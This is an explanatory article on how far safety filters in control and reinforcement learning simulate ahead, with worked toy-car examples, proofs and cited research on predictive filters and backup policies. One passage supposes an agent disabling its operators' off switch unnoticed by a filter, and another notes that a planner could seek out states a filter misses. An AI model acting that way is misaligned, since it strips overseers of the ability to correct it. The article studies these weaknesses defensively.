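# How far safety filters look ahead compared with the planners they check

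## What is a safety filter's lookahead horizon?

A safety filter checks the actions a machine is about to take and blocks or changes the dangerous ones. The planner, which proposes those actions, may be a hand-written controller, a policy learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), or a software agent built around a large language model. Researchers in reinforcement learning and formal verification usually call the filter a shield.

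The lookahead horizon, written H, is the number of future steps that the filter checks, counting the proposed action as step 1. It matters because harm is often delayed. An action that does no immediate damage can still guarantee damage several seconds later, and a filter with too short a horizon will allow it.

### The loop

The filter works in a cycle. Sensors report the state, a set of variables sufficient to predict how the system will behave. For a car, these are the position, speed and heading of the car and of whatever is near it. The planner proposes an action, such as a steering angle or a purchase. The filter uses a model of how actions change states to check whether the proposed action is acceptable, then passes it, blocks it or replaces it. The world moves to a new state and the cycle repeats, perhaps many times a second.

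Safety filters are attractive largely because they let designers handle safety and the task separately. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that brings the rival methods under one theory, shows that with a perfect filter, the planner's designers could ignore safety and the filter's designers could ignore the task. Perfect filters are rarely available because they take too much computation. Real filters also receive only the command the planner is currently proposing. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, defines an ideal filter that changes the planner's commands as little as possible over the whole future, but notes that it would need the planner's future commands as an input.

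### When a car can no longer stop

The designer of a filter first defines the failure set, which is the set of states that count as harm. For a car, it might contain every state in which the car touches something.

Suppose a car is doing 70 mph towards a lorry that blocks the whole road, and its filter, for simplicity, runs once a second. The car's braking distance is 75 metres, according to the British Highway Code figures in Driving Theory 4 All's *Learning to drive*. (The Code adds 21 metres for a human driver's thinking time, which an automatic filter can mostly do without.) If the lorry is 100 metres away, full braking stops the car with 25 metres to spare. But the planner proposes one more second at 70 mph. The car hits nothing during that second, but it travels 31 metres, leaving too little room to stop. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the lorry about 3.4 seconds later at roughly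 20 mph.

At 100 metres the car is in a recoverable state, because some sequence of actions would keep it out of the failure set forever. At 69 metres, still at 70 mph, it is in an irrecoverable state: it has not failed yet, but no action can prevent it from failing. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Wabersich and colleagues describe a car whose steering is wrong for a fraction of a second, which leaves it still on the road but unable to take the bend. Which positions are recoverable depends on speed. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the recoverable states of a model car on a small race track and found that the region shrank inward from the edges of the track as the car went faster.

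A filter has to keep the system out of both irrecoverable states and the failure set indefinitely, and no computer can check infinitely many steps one at a time. A filter can instead use a controlled invariant set, which is a set of states that the system can always stay inside by choosing suitable actions. In symbols, if f(x, u) is the state that follows when the system takes action u in state x, a set Ω is controlled invariant when every x in Ω has some u for which f(x, u) is also in Ω. If Ω contains no failure states, a system that starts inside it can avoid failure indefinitely. Small sets of this kind are easy to find, but large ones are hard to construct. For example, all the positions in which a robot stands still and touches nothing form a controlled invariant set, provided that nothing else moves. A filter that confined the robot to them would keep it safe but stop it from doing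 anything useful.

### Vetoing and replacing

Some filters can only reject a proposed action, not replace it, on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that "taking no action" is normally an action like any other, most often a command made up of zeros. The effect of that command depends on the machine. The commands to Wang and colleagues' model car are accelerations, so a zero command keeps the car at its present speed and rate of turn, and it leaves the track when the bend next changes. Stopping would also violate their specification, which sets a minimum speed.

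A safety filter on a language model, commonly called a guardrail, usually vetoes an agent's action by having the agent refuse. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent causes a crash if it refuses to steer a car heading fast for an obstacle. They tested a veto-only guardrail on three language models that steered a simulated vehicle among obstacles. It had the lowest failure rate in the comparison, but only because each refusal ended the simulation. The vehicle reached its goal no more often than it did without a guardrail.

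Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis halted in the middle of intersections, and other cars had to swerve around them, Fortune (2025) reported. The safety researcher Philip Koopman explained in Newsday that driverless cars generally stop and ask for remote help when their software cannot decide what to do. He blamed the company's inability to assist so many cars at once rather than a fault in the cars. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Whether a separate filter or the driving software ordered the stops, stopping was the default, and its safety depended on conditions that failed that day.

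Alternatively, a filter can supply a safe action of its own. Krasowski and colleagues sort these designs by how they change the planner's proposal. Action replacement swaps it for a known safe action, such as emergency braking, or for a random one from the safe set. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. Action masking lets the planner choose only among safe actions from the start. The choice of design affects how the machine moves. When Wabersich and colleagues used a simple switching filter to hold an inverted pendulum within limits, it succeeded, but the motor's torque jumped rapidly back and forth near the boundary.

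A replacement action helps only while the system can still recover. Pandya and colleagues paired a recovery policy that worked well by itself with a monitor trained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. Success rates barely rose, because the monitor raised the alarm too late for the recovery policy to help.

### Monitor, fallback and intervention

Hsu and colleagues argue that all provably correct safety filters share three parts: a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, such as braking to a halt; a monitor that tests the proposed action; and an intervention scheme that determines what the system does when the test fails.

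The monitor is a function Δ(x, u) of the state and the proposed action. It may pass an action, by returning a value of zero or more, only if x is not a failure and the fallback would avoid failure forever from every next state that the model allows under disturbances within stated bounds. The monitor may therefore reject harmless actions, but it may never pass a harmful one. Whenever the fallback's own action would pass the monitor, the intervention scheme must let through an action that also passes, whatever the planner proposed.

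The authors conclude from this that if the system starts in a state where the fallback passes the monitor, it never enters the failure set. Each action the filter allows leads to a state from which the fallback still works, so the next cycle also has at least one acceptable action, and so on indefinitely. The filter may never use the fallback, but it must keep it available. In one of their examples, a robot explores an unmapped building. The filter rejects any action after which the robot could not brake to a full stop within H steps inside the space already known to be free, and it brakes instead.

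The theorem holds for every planner, no matter how intelligent it is or how far ahead it plans, as long as the monitor meets its definition. That definition is demanding because it requires a correct model, valid bounds on disturbances and a failure set that includes the harms people care about.

The main families of filter differ mostly in how the monitor works:

- One-step rule checks compare the proposed action, or the state right after it, with a list of forbidden things; most existing guardrails for language-model agents are of this type.
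- Bounded simulation runs the model forward for H steps and rejects the action if a failure turns up.
- Predictive safety filters also plan a limited number of steps, but they require the planned path to end in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe from then on.
- Reachability-based filters, and many shields, work backwards from the failure set in advance to find the states from which failure is avoidable, and at run time they look up where the proposed action leads.
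- Control barrier functions assign each state a number that is zero or more throughout a safe set, and the filter limits how fast that number may fall at each step.

### What "horizon" can mean

People use "lookahead horizon" for at least three quantities, and a filter can have a small value for one and a large value for another.

The lookahead horizon H is the number of steps a filter simulates. In the lorry example, a filter that simulates the proposed second at 70 mph followed by full braking finds the collision in step 5, so it blocks the proposal while the car can still stop only if H is at least 5. The time that H covers depends on the length of a step. Ten steps cover ten seconds for that filter, but a tenth of a second for one that runs a hundred times a second.

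A safety filter's guarantee can last longer than its simulation. Bounded simulation alone guarantees safety for only H steps, and the state at the end may be irrecoverable. This can be acceptable for a task of fixed length. In Krasowski and colleagues' framework, the last state of such a task must be safe in itself, but no safe action needs to exist after it. A car on a road has no such last state. Hsu and colleagues require safety at all future times because a mission usually lasts longer than anything the robot can plan or predict explicitly. A predictive safety filter satisfies this requirement with a finite simulation and a terminal set, while a barrier function does so with a one-step test. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the discrete-time barrier condition as a "one-step-ahead safety filter", although its guarantee covers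 all future times. The term "one-step" is ambiguous because it also fits a crude rule check that guarantees nothing beyond the next state.

The planning horizon is the number of steps over which the planner evaluates the results of its actions. A planner may compare fifty-step plans but submit only the first action, so the filter has to judge that action without seeing the other forty-nine. Some filters also simulate the planner. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that each simulate the planner for a while and then a backup policy, which is a fixed recovery behaviour. Model predictive shielding simulates the planner for one control interval before switching to the backup, while gatekeeper searches for the latest switch that is still safe. Two filters that simulate equally far ahead can therefore spend very different shares of that time simulating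 the planner.

### Other ways for a filter to fall short

A long lookahead does not help if the simulation is wrong. The 75 metres in the example is a typical figure, and on ice a filter that relied on it would pass irrecoverable states at any value of H. However, Krasowski and colleagues allow a much simplified model as long as it over-approximates the real system, meaning that its predictions include everything the system might do. Such a model gives the planner less freedom but does not reduce safety.

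Filters also differ in how many futures they consider. If the filter in the lorry example simulated only the future in which the car holds its speed, then with H = 4 it would step in at any distance under 125 metres, even at 120, where the car could continue at 70 mph for another second and still have room to brake. A robot that must be safe against anything the people around it might do may find no acceptable action and stand still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Weighting futures by probability lets the robot move, but Hsu and colleagues warn that it leaves the robot vulnerable to events predicted to be unlikely.

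Some harms are missing from a filter's failure set. Designers often narrow the set on purpose, and Krasowski and colleagues report that in practice the specification often excludes unavoidable collisions caused by others. Other omissions are discovered only in use. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). By October California had a rule to fine companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). A filter whose failure set contains only collisions would allow a car to park across the exit of a fire station, however many steps it simulated.

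## Which delayed harms does a short lookahead miss?

Even a filter with a complete failure set and a perfect model lets some harms through if it stops simulating too soon. If each action in a given state also always leads to the same next state, we can calculate exactly how many steps such a filter must simulate. That number depends on how long the system can put off a failure it can no longer prevent, not on how far ahead the planner plans.

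### How long the system can put off failure

Roboticists call the irrecoverable states of a moving machine "inevitable collision states", a term that Fraichard and Asama (2003) introduced. Fraichard later added that a vehicle has to reason about the future "over an appropriate time horizon". To choose that horizon, a designer needs to know how long an unavoidable failure can take to happen.

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, call a state k-irrecoverable if the system is certain to enter the failure set within k steps, whatever it does. A state that is 3-irrecoverable is also 4-irrecoverable, so the useful number is the smallest k that fits a state x, written k(x) here. Even with the best possible actions, the system can delay failure only until step k(x).

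Working backwards from failure gives k(x). If every action in a state leads directly into the failure set, the state has k = 1. If every action leads to failure or to a state with k = 1, and at least one leads to a state with k = 1, the state has k = 2, and so on. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, use this kind of recursion to mark the states a learning agent should avoid.

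The counterpart in two-player games is the attractor of a target, the set of positions from which one player can force the game into the target. *Generalised Reachability Games* (2026) sorts those positions by the number of steps needed. If other drivers can push a car towards a collision, they act as that player, and k(x) becomes the number of steps within which they can force the collision.

### A car and a wall

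The simplest simulating filter checks the proposed action followed by every possible sequence of H − 1 further actions. It passes the proposal if at least one sequence avoids the failure set. Otherwise, it blocks the proposal and substitutes an action that passes. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, built a filter like this for video games, where they could use the game itself as an exact model.

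In a toy example, such a filter guards a car heading for a wall. The car has a whole-number speed v, from 0 to 5, and is a distance d from the wall. At each step, the planner lowers the speed by 1, keeps it, or raises it by 1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. The car crashes if d falls below 0.

At speed 5 and distance 14, the planner proposes to hold the speed. After that step, the filter needs to check only full braking, because it always leaves the car farther from the wall than any other action would. The table compares braking at once with holding the speed for one step and then braking.

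| Step | Hold, then brake: speed | Hold, then brake: distance | Brake at once: speed | Brake at once: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 14 | 5 | 14 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 (crash) | 0 | 4 |

If the car holds its speed, it crashes on step 5. Filters with H = 1 to 4 stop simulating before then, so they allow the action. A filter with H = 5 finds the crash and blocks the action. Braking at once would have stopped the car with a distance of 4 to spare.

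Under full braking, a car at speed v travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1, or v(v − 1)/2, before it stops. It can avoid the wall if and only if d is at least that distance, which is 10 at speed 5. At that speed, the car's state is recoverable at distance 14 but irrecoverable at distance 9, with k = 4.

Filters with a short lookahead do intervene eventually. With H = 4, one step later, at distance 9, every action fails the filter's test. If the filter brakes from then on, the car hits the wall at speed 1. With H = 1 and a planner that keeps proposing full speed, the filter first intervenes at distance 4, and the car hits the wall at speed 3.

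### How much lookahead is enough

More generally, let K be the largest k(x) among the irrecoverable states that the system can enter in one step from a recoverable state. The filter blocks every entry into an irrecoverable state if and only if H − 1 is at least K.

To prove it, suppose the system is in a recoverable state and the planner proposes an action that leads to an irrecoverable state y. The action is step 1, so the filter has H − 1 steps left to simulate from y.

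- If H − 1 is at least k(y), every sequence of actions reaches the failure set before the simulation ends, and the filter blocks the proposal.
- If H − 1 is less than k(y), some sequence survives the whole simulation, because k(y) is the smallest number of steps within which failure is certain. The filter passes the proposal.

The filter therefore catches the entry into y exactly when H − 1 ≥ k(y). It catches every entry exactly when H − 1 is at least the largest value of k, which is the rule.

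The toy car has K = 4, so H = 5 is enough at every speed and distance. If its top speed were V instead of 5, it would need H = V.

This filter's only possible error is to pass a harmful action. If an action leads to a recoverable state, some continuation survives forever, so the filter passes the action for any H. A longer lookahead takes more computing time, since n actions give up to n^H sequences to try, but it never removes a harmless option. Filters that must allow for uncertain futures do lose harmless options as the lookahead grows. In the driving experiments of *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a much longer horizon eliminated all collisions with moving obstacles, but the safety controller also took over far more often.

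### Why the length of the plan does not matter

Now suppose that H − 1 is at least K and that the system starts in a recoverable state. At least one action leads to another recoverable state, so the filter has an action it can pass. It blocks every action that leads to a failure or an irrecoverable state, so the system is in a recoverable state after one step, whatever the planner proposes. By the same induction as in Hsu and colleagues' theorem, the system is also in a recoverable state after every later step, and so it never fails.

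Like that theorem, this result holds however far ahead the planner plans. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) uses the same induction to let a learning agent explore safely. The assumption about the start is necessary, since *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no fixed policy can guarantee safety outside the recoverable states.

Suppose the planner has a 201-step plan to drive the toy car into the wall at full speed from a distance of 1,000. A filter with H = 5 passes the first 198 proposals, which bring the car to distance 10. It blocks the 199th and brakes, and the car stops at distance 0, as close as it can get without crashing. The filter didn't need to check most of the plan because it could intervene at every step. It only had to detect the last step at which braking could still prevent a crash, and in this model the crash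 comes at most five steps after that.

A filter with H = 4 would have stopped this plan too. The only irrecoverable state it cannot detect in time is speed 5 at distance 9, and a car that starts at distance 1,000 and holds a speed of 5 goes from 15 to 10 without passing through 9. If the car starts at 999, it reaches 9 and the same filter lets it crash. A filter whose lookahead is one step too short may therefore pass many tests. Whether it fails in use depends on whether the planner happens to reach a state the filter misses, or has an incentive to seek one out.

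### Kinds of delayed harm

A short lookahead misses a harm when the last chance to avoid it passes before the harm falls within the lookahead. A harm that takes a long time to develop can therefore be easy to stop if it stays avoidable until shortly before it happens, while one that follows much sooner can be missed if it becomes unavoidable early.

A short lookahead misses harms that an early act makes unavoidable long before they happen. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that looks two squares ahead. It avoids a nearby vat of acid but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another vat. Once on the belt, the robot can't escape, so the lookahead has to cover the whole trip along it. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, point out the same weakness in shields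 that simulate a limited number of steps. In the Atari game Bowling, the harm comes hundreds of frames after the act that causes it.

Other harms, such as hitting the wall after a long drive towards it, remain reversible until shortly before they happen. In the basketball game Double Dunk, a player who steps out of bounds incurs a penalty, but could have avoided it by moving the other way a few frames earlier. Giacobbe and Kroening call a safety rule "shallow" if the player could still have avoided every violation from some state at most ten frames before it. This definition limits k, and they expected a lookahead of ten frames or fewer to be enough for such rules. The filter can ignore the agent's earlier movement towards the line, even if it lasted a minute.

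A filter's state has to include a running total to catch harms that build up in small amounts. In the game Boxing, a hundred hits knock the player out. If the state shows where the two boxers stand but not how many hits the player has taken, the filter has to start its count from zero at every step and will always allow one more hit. Simulating further ahead does not help, because the missing information is about the past. Giacobbe and Kroening included the total in the state, and marked a state as unsafe when the total reached a hundred.

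A harm of this sort may be easy to stop once the total is part of the state. In Assault, a player who fires too often overheats the gun and loses a life. The screen shows the heat as a bar, and the player can prevent overheating by stopping as late as the last frame before it, so a filter that tracks the bar can block the final shot with a very short lookahead. If the heat kept rising after the player stopped firing, the lookahead would have to cover that rise too. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) treats the general case by defining failure over the whole history of states, and proves that its filter then works for any task policy. But a filter that intervenes only when it must will still let the planner use up its entire allowance.

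A filter needs the longest lookahead to catch actions that remove a later means of recovery. For example, the toy car could have a fourth action that holds its speed for one step and permanently disables the brakes. If the planner takes this action at speed 1 and distance 1,000, the car ends up at distance 999 with no way to slow down, and it crashes 1,000 steps later. On a road of that length, the new action raises K from 4 to 1,000, so the filter needs H = 1,001. If the road can be any length, no value of H is large enough.

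A designer can avoid this by adding the loss of the brakes to the failure set, so that a filter with H = 1 blocks the act. But the designer has to anticipate the problem, and the rule will sometimes forbid something harmless, such as disconnecting a parked car's brakes for repair.

Lookahead does not help if the means of recovery lies outside the filter's model. For example, an agent might disable its operators' off switch. If the agent still has plenty of safe actions available, the state is recoverable and the filter passes the act at any H. But the operators can then no longer step in if the model or the failure set turns out to be wrong.

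### When no finite lookahead is enough

The rule is useful only if K is finite. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) assumes that there is a finite number H\* such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of H\* actions leads to failure. No k(x) is then greater than H\*, so a filter with H = H\* + 1 always looks far enough.

Their example is a driver avoiding a pedestrian, who never needs to plan further ahead than the time it takes to stop the car. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) similarly requires the horizon to exceed the stopping time for filters that fall back on braking. Tan and colleagues also assume a finite limit, which they expect to hold when the machine responds well enough to its controls and the failure set is reasonable.

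Thomas and colleagues do not use a separate filter. They train the planner itself with a penalty of C for every step after a failure, and H\* determines how large C must be. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and each further step into the future multiplies their weight by a discount factor γ, a safe action is worth more than an unsafe one whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H\* − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed about 0.11 if H\* is 10 and about 151 if H\* is 500. Nobody knows H\* beforehand. Thomas and colleagues tried simulations of 5 and 10 steps, found that 10 worked slightly better and used it throughout. Ideally, the simulations would be longer than H\*, but longer simulations let errors in a learned model grow larger.

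A finite H\* always exists if the system has a finite number of states. When we count backwards from failure, each value of k up to the largest belongs to at least one state, so the largest k cannot exceed the number of irrecoverable states. This bound can be too large to help a designer. For example, the Atari console's 128 bytes of memory can hold 2^1024 different patterns.

When states vary continuously, H\* may not exist. For example, a system's state might be a single number x that becomes 2x + u at each step, where the controller chooses u between −1 and 1. The system fails if x goes above 10 or below −10. At x = 1, the controller can hold the system in place forever by choosing u = −1 at every step. At x = 1.001, even with u = −1, the excess over 1 doubles at each step, and x passes 10 on step 14. Starting from 1.000001, x passes 10 on step 24. Every state just above 1 is irrecoverable,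 and the closer it is to 1, the longer failure takes. A slightly weak correction at x = 1 can put the system in any of these states. Each extra step of lookahead only halves the range of states that the filter misses, so no finite H catches them all.

Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, describe when this happens. Let R_i be the set of states from which the controller can avoid failure for at least i steps. As i grows, R_i either shrinks or stays the same. If R_{i+1} equals R_i, the sets never shrink again, R_i contains exactly the recoverable states, and H\* exists and is at most i. But they report that the shrinking never stops in one of the most popular settings in control theory. In that setting, a linear system has no disturbances, the controller could steer it to any state if its commands were unlimited, and its states and commands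 must stay within flat-sided regions around zero. The doubling system fits this description.

The difficulty remains. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) gives two algorithms for a related calculation, in which the controller is already fixed, but neither is guaranteed to finish. A designer can stop such a calculation after t steps, but the result is then no better than a bounded simulation because it guarantees safety only for the next t steps, as *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019) notes.

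Randomness causes a separate problem. Xiong and colleagues call a state potentially unsafe if every action has some chance of leading to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. If disturbances can be any size, every state may meet this definition. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes such disturbances, so it requires only a high probability of staying safe over a finite number of steps.

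### Inaction rollouts

Researchers who penalise side effects ran into the same problem with delay. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a method meant to keep agents from doing needless damage during their tasks, without a list of everything they must not damage. The method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward at every step. The penalty measures how far the current state departs from a baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action.

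A penalty misses delayed damage if it only compares the state right after each action with a baseline in which the agent did nothing at that step. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase will fall off the end and break. Right after the action, the vase is intact, so the agent isn't penalized. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the baseline also contains a broken vase and the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

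The solution was to simulate two futures, called inaction rollouts. One starts from the current state and the other from the baseline, and in both the agent does nothing from then on. The vase breaks in the first and survives in the second. A related method by Alexander Turner and colleagues compares the two futures at a single later time, and misses any effect that appears after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step, with less weight on later ones. In one version the penalty is

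1 − (1 − γ)(R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …),

where R_k measures how easily the agent could get from the first future to the second after k steps. If R_k is 1 until the vase breaks on step m, and 0 from then on, the sum comes to γ^m. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.98 for a vase that breaks after two steps and less than 0.01 for one that breaks after 500. The method has no cut-off, but long-delayed damage costs the agent almost nothing.

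The simulating filter described earlier checks whether any sequence of actions could still prevent the harm, while inaction rollouts simulate what happens if the agent does nothing more. If the agent could lift the vase off the belt again, the filter would let it put the vase there and would step in only at the last chance to prevent the harm. The penalty applies as soon as the agent puts the vase on the belt, because the agent doesn't remove it in the rollouts.

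Assuming inaction also produces mistakes. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash. If an agent spills coffee in the car, the rollouts with and without the spill end in the same wreck, so the agent isn't penalized for the spill. Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a more sensible default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that suits every task.

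## How can a finite lookahead give lasting safety?

A planned path can meet every constraint within a filter's horizon and still end at high speed close to an obstacle just beyond the horizon, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out. A predictive safety filter avoids this by requiring the path to end in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system safe from then on.

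### The predictive safety filter

In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed a filter of this kind for reinforcement learning. They wanted the filter to enforce a machine's safety limits so that any learning algorithm could control the machine as if it had none.

The filter is based on model predictive control, a standard technique in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. The filter searches for a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the one the planner has just proposed, whereas an ordinary model predictive controller searches for the plan that does the task best.

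At each step, the filter measures the state x and receives the proposed action p. It then chooses a plan of H actions, u_1 to u_H, that makes

|u_1 − p|²

as small as possible, under four conditions:

- The simulation starts from the present state, so x_0 = x, and follows the model, so x_k = f(x_{k−1}, u_k).
- The machine is able to carry out every action u_k.
- No simulated state x_k is in the failure set.
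- The last state, x_H, is in the terminal set.

If some valid plan begins with the planner's action p, the filter lets p through unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest action that begins a valid plan. The filter carries out only this first action, u_1, and repeats the calculation at the next step. The rest of the plan is needed only to show that a way to safety exists.

The terminal condition provides the long-term guarantee, as *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for linear systems. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the terminal set can be small and simple, because planning at run time enlarges the region from which the filter can guarantee safety. This spares the designer a hard calculation in advance, but the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. For a linear model with flat-sided limits, the problem is a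 quadratic program, which computers solve efficiently, but for a nonlinear model it is usually nonconvex and much harder to solve.

### Why the filter never runs out of plans

The guarantee depends on recursive feasibility, which means that if the filter can find a valid plan now, it can also find one at the next step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains how to construct the next plan from the current one by removing the action just carried out, moving the others forward one place, and adding one action from the terminal controller at the end.

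Suppose the current plan is u_1, …, u_H and the machine carries out u_1. If the model is exact, the machine is now in the predicted state x_1. The remaining actions take it through states x_2 to x_H, all of which the filter has already checked. Since x_H is in the terminal set, the terminal controller has an action t that keeps the machine in that set. The sequence u_2, …, u_H, t is therefore a valid plan of H steps from the new state. The same argument applies at every later step, so the filter always has a valid plan and the machine never enters the failure set.

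Like Hsu and colleagues' theorem, this result holds for every planner. Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* that recursive feasibility does not depend on the quantity the filter minimises, and so does not depend on the proposed action.

The proof needs a valid plan at the start, an exact model, fixed constraints and a calculation that finishes in time. A filter can handle an unfinished calculation by storing its last valid plan. If the filter in *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) cannot certify a new plan, it follows the old one to the end and then switches to the terminal controller.

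Model errors can also push the machine into a state with no valid plan. To handle this, *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem that penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them. This problem always has a solution, and its solutions steer the machine back towards states where the original filter works.

### The car with a terminal set

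The simplest terminal set for the toy car is every state where the car is at rest and has not hit the wall. The terminal controller keeps the speed at 0.

With the terminal set, a short horizon makes the filter restrictive rather than unsafe. The car can lose only 1 unit of speed per step, so if the proposed action brings it to speed v, it needs v more steps to stop. A valid plan therefore exists only if v is at most H − 1. A filter with H = 3 rejects any action that brings the car above speed 2, even when the wall is 1,000 away. Without the terminal set, the same filter lets the car travel at speed 5 and hit the wall.

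In the next table, the car starts at speed 1 and distance 5, and the planner tries to accelerate at every step. The filter has H = 3.

| Step | Speed | Distance | Proposed speed | Filter's plan (speeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

The filter allows the first proposal. On step 2, it holds the car at speed 2, the closest safe speed to the proposed 3. On steps 3 and 4, the only valid plan is the previous one moved forward, with a step at rest added to the end. The car stops just short of the wall.

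A designer can allow higher speeds by lengthening the horizon H or enlarging the terminal set. Suppose the terminal set contains every state with a speed of at most s from which full braking avoids the wall. The filter then allows speeds up to H − 1 + s, so with H = 3 and s = 2 the car can reach a speed of 4. With s = 5, the terminal set contains every recoverable state, so H = 1 is enough at any speed.

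When a filter uses a terminal set, lengthening the horizon never removes an option, because the terminal controller can extend any valid plan of H steps to a valid plan of H + 1 steps by adding an action. As H grows, the filter permits more of the recoverable states. Bounded simulation without a terminal set permits too many states when H is small and rules out more of them as H grows.

Even with a very long horizon, a filter with a terminal set may reject some recoverable states, because some systems can stay safe forever without reaching that set. For example, Wang and colleagues' model car has to stay above a minimum speed, so it cannot stay safe by stopping. Its terminal set would have to be something like a lap that the car can repeat indefinitely.

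### How much different filters permit

Filters with the same horizon can permit very different actions. When disturbances can push the machine off its planned path, the filter needs both a path and a rule for correcting deviations. The original predictive filter uses a rule fixed in advance, while Leeman and colleagues used system level synthesis to choose the path and the rule together at every step.

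The original and new filters both looked ten steps ahead in a test on a model with two variables, position and velocity, each limited to between −5 and 5. The new filter permitted a set of states almost as large as the largest that any filter could permit, and much larger than the original filter's set. It also made milder corrections. Because both filters looked equally far ahead, the length of the lookahead cannot explain the difference.

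The new filter took about 66 milliseconds per decision, against 5 for the original. Leeman and colleagues also designed a fast version, which took 0.03 milliseconds. It calculates a set of safe states in advance, and at run time it checks only whether the proposed action keeps the machine in that set. If the action does not, a stored controller takes over. This controller may leave the set for a while, but it always returns within ten steps without breaking a constraint. However, the fast version may intervene more often and more strongly.

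### Backup policies

A safety filter can also save computing time by simulating one fixed recovery behaviour instead of searching for the best plan. In *Applied Safety Critical Control*, Gurriet (2020) showed that if a designer has a backup policy that stabilises the machine, simulating that policy over a finite horizon is enough to get the information for a safety filter. He applied the method to a Segway, an industrial robot arm, a quadrotor drone and a lower-body exoskeleton.

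Kim and colleagues compare three filters built on this idea. Each requires a simulated path that avoids the failure set and ends in a terminal set, but they use the backup policy differently:

- Model predictive shielding, which tests a switch after one control interval, lets the planner act for that interval if the simulated path is valid. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.
- Gatekeeper, which looks for the latest safe switch up to a search horizon, lets the planner act if any switching time later than the present works.
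- A backup barrier function describes the set of states from which the backup policy, started immediately, would reach the terminal set safely. The filter changes the planner's action as little as it needs to in order to stay in that set. The backup policy itself never runs.

The time allowed for the backup policy has the same effect here as H had for the toy car. If that time is zero, the backup barrier function permits only the terminal set. Allowing more time enlarges the permitted set.

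Kim and colleagues prove that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper that tries only one switching time. Gatekeeper therefore avoids overriding the planner in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others. The same comparison holds between gatekeeper and the backup barrier function, except possibly at the edge of the region where the barrier function does not override the planner.

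In the extra states, the backup policy would fail now or after one interval, but would work if the planner stayed in control for longer first. The toy car has no such states, since braking at once is always its safest option. One of Kim and colleagues' simulations does have them. In it, a robot has to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy is to retreat into a pocket in the side wall, and the terminal set includes the pocket and the goal.

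In a second simulation, a car drives along a clear motorway lane. The next lane has a moving obstacle, and the backup policy is to change to an empty lane beyond it. The table gives the share of time the planner kept control, averaged over five trials.

| Filter | Hallway | Reached the end of the hallway? | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
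| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two filters, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once and then left when a later switch became safe. On the motorway, the first two filters made the car change lanes when it could have driven straight on.

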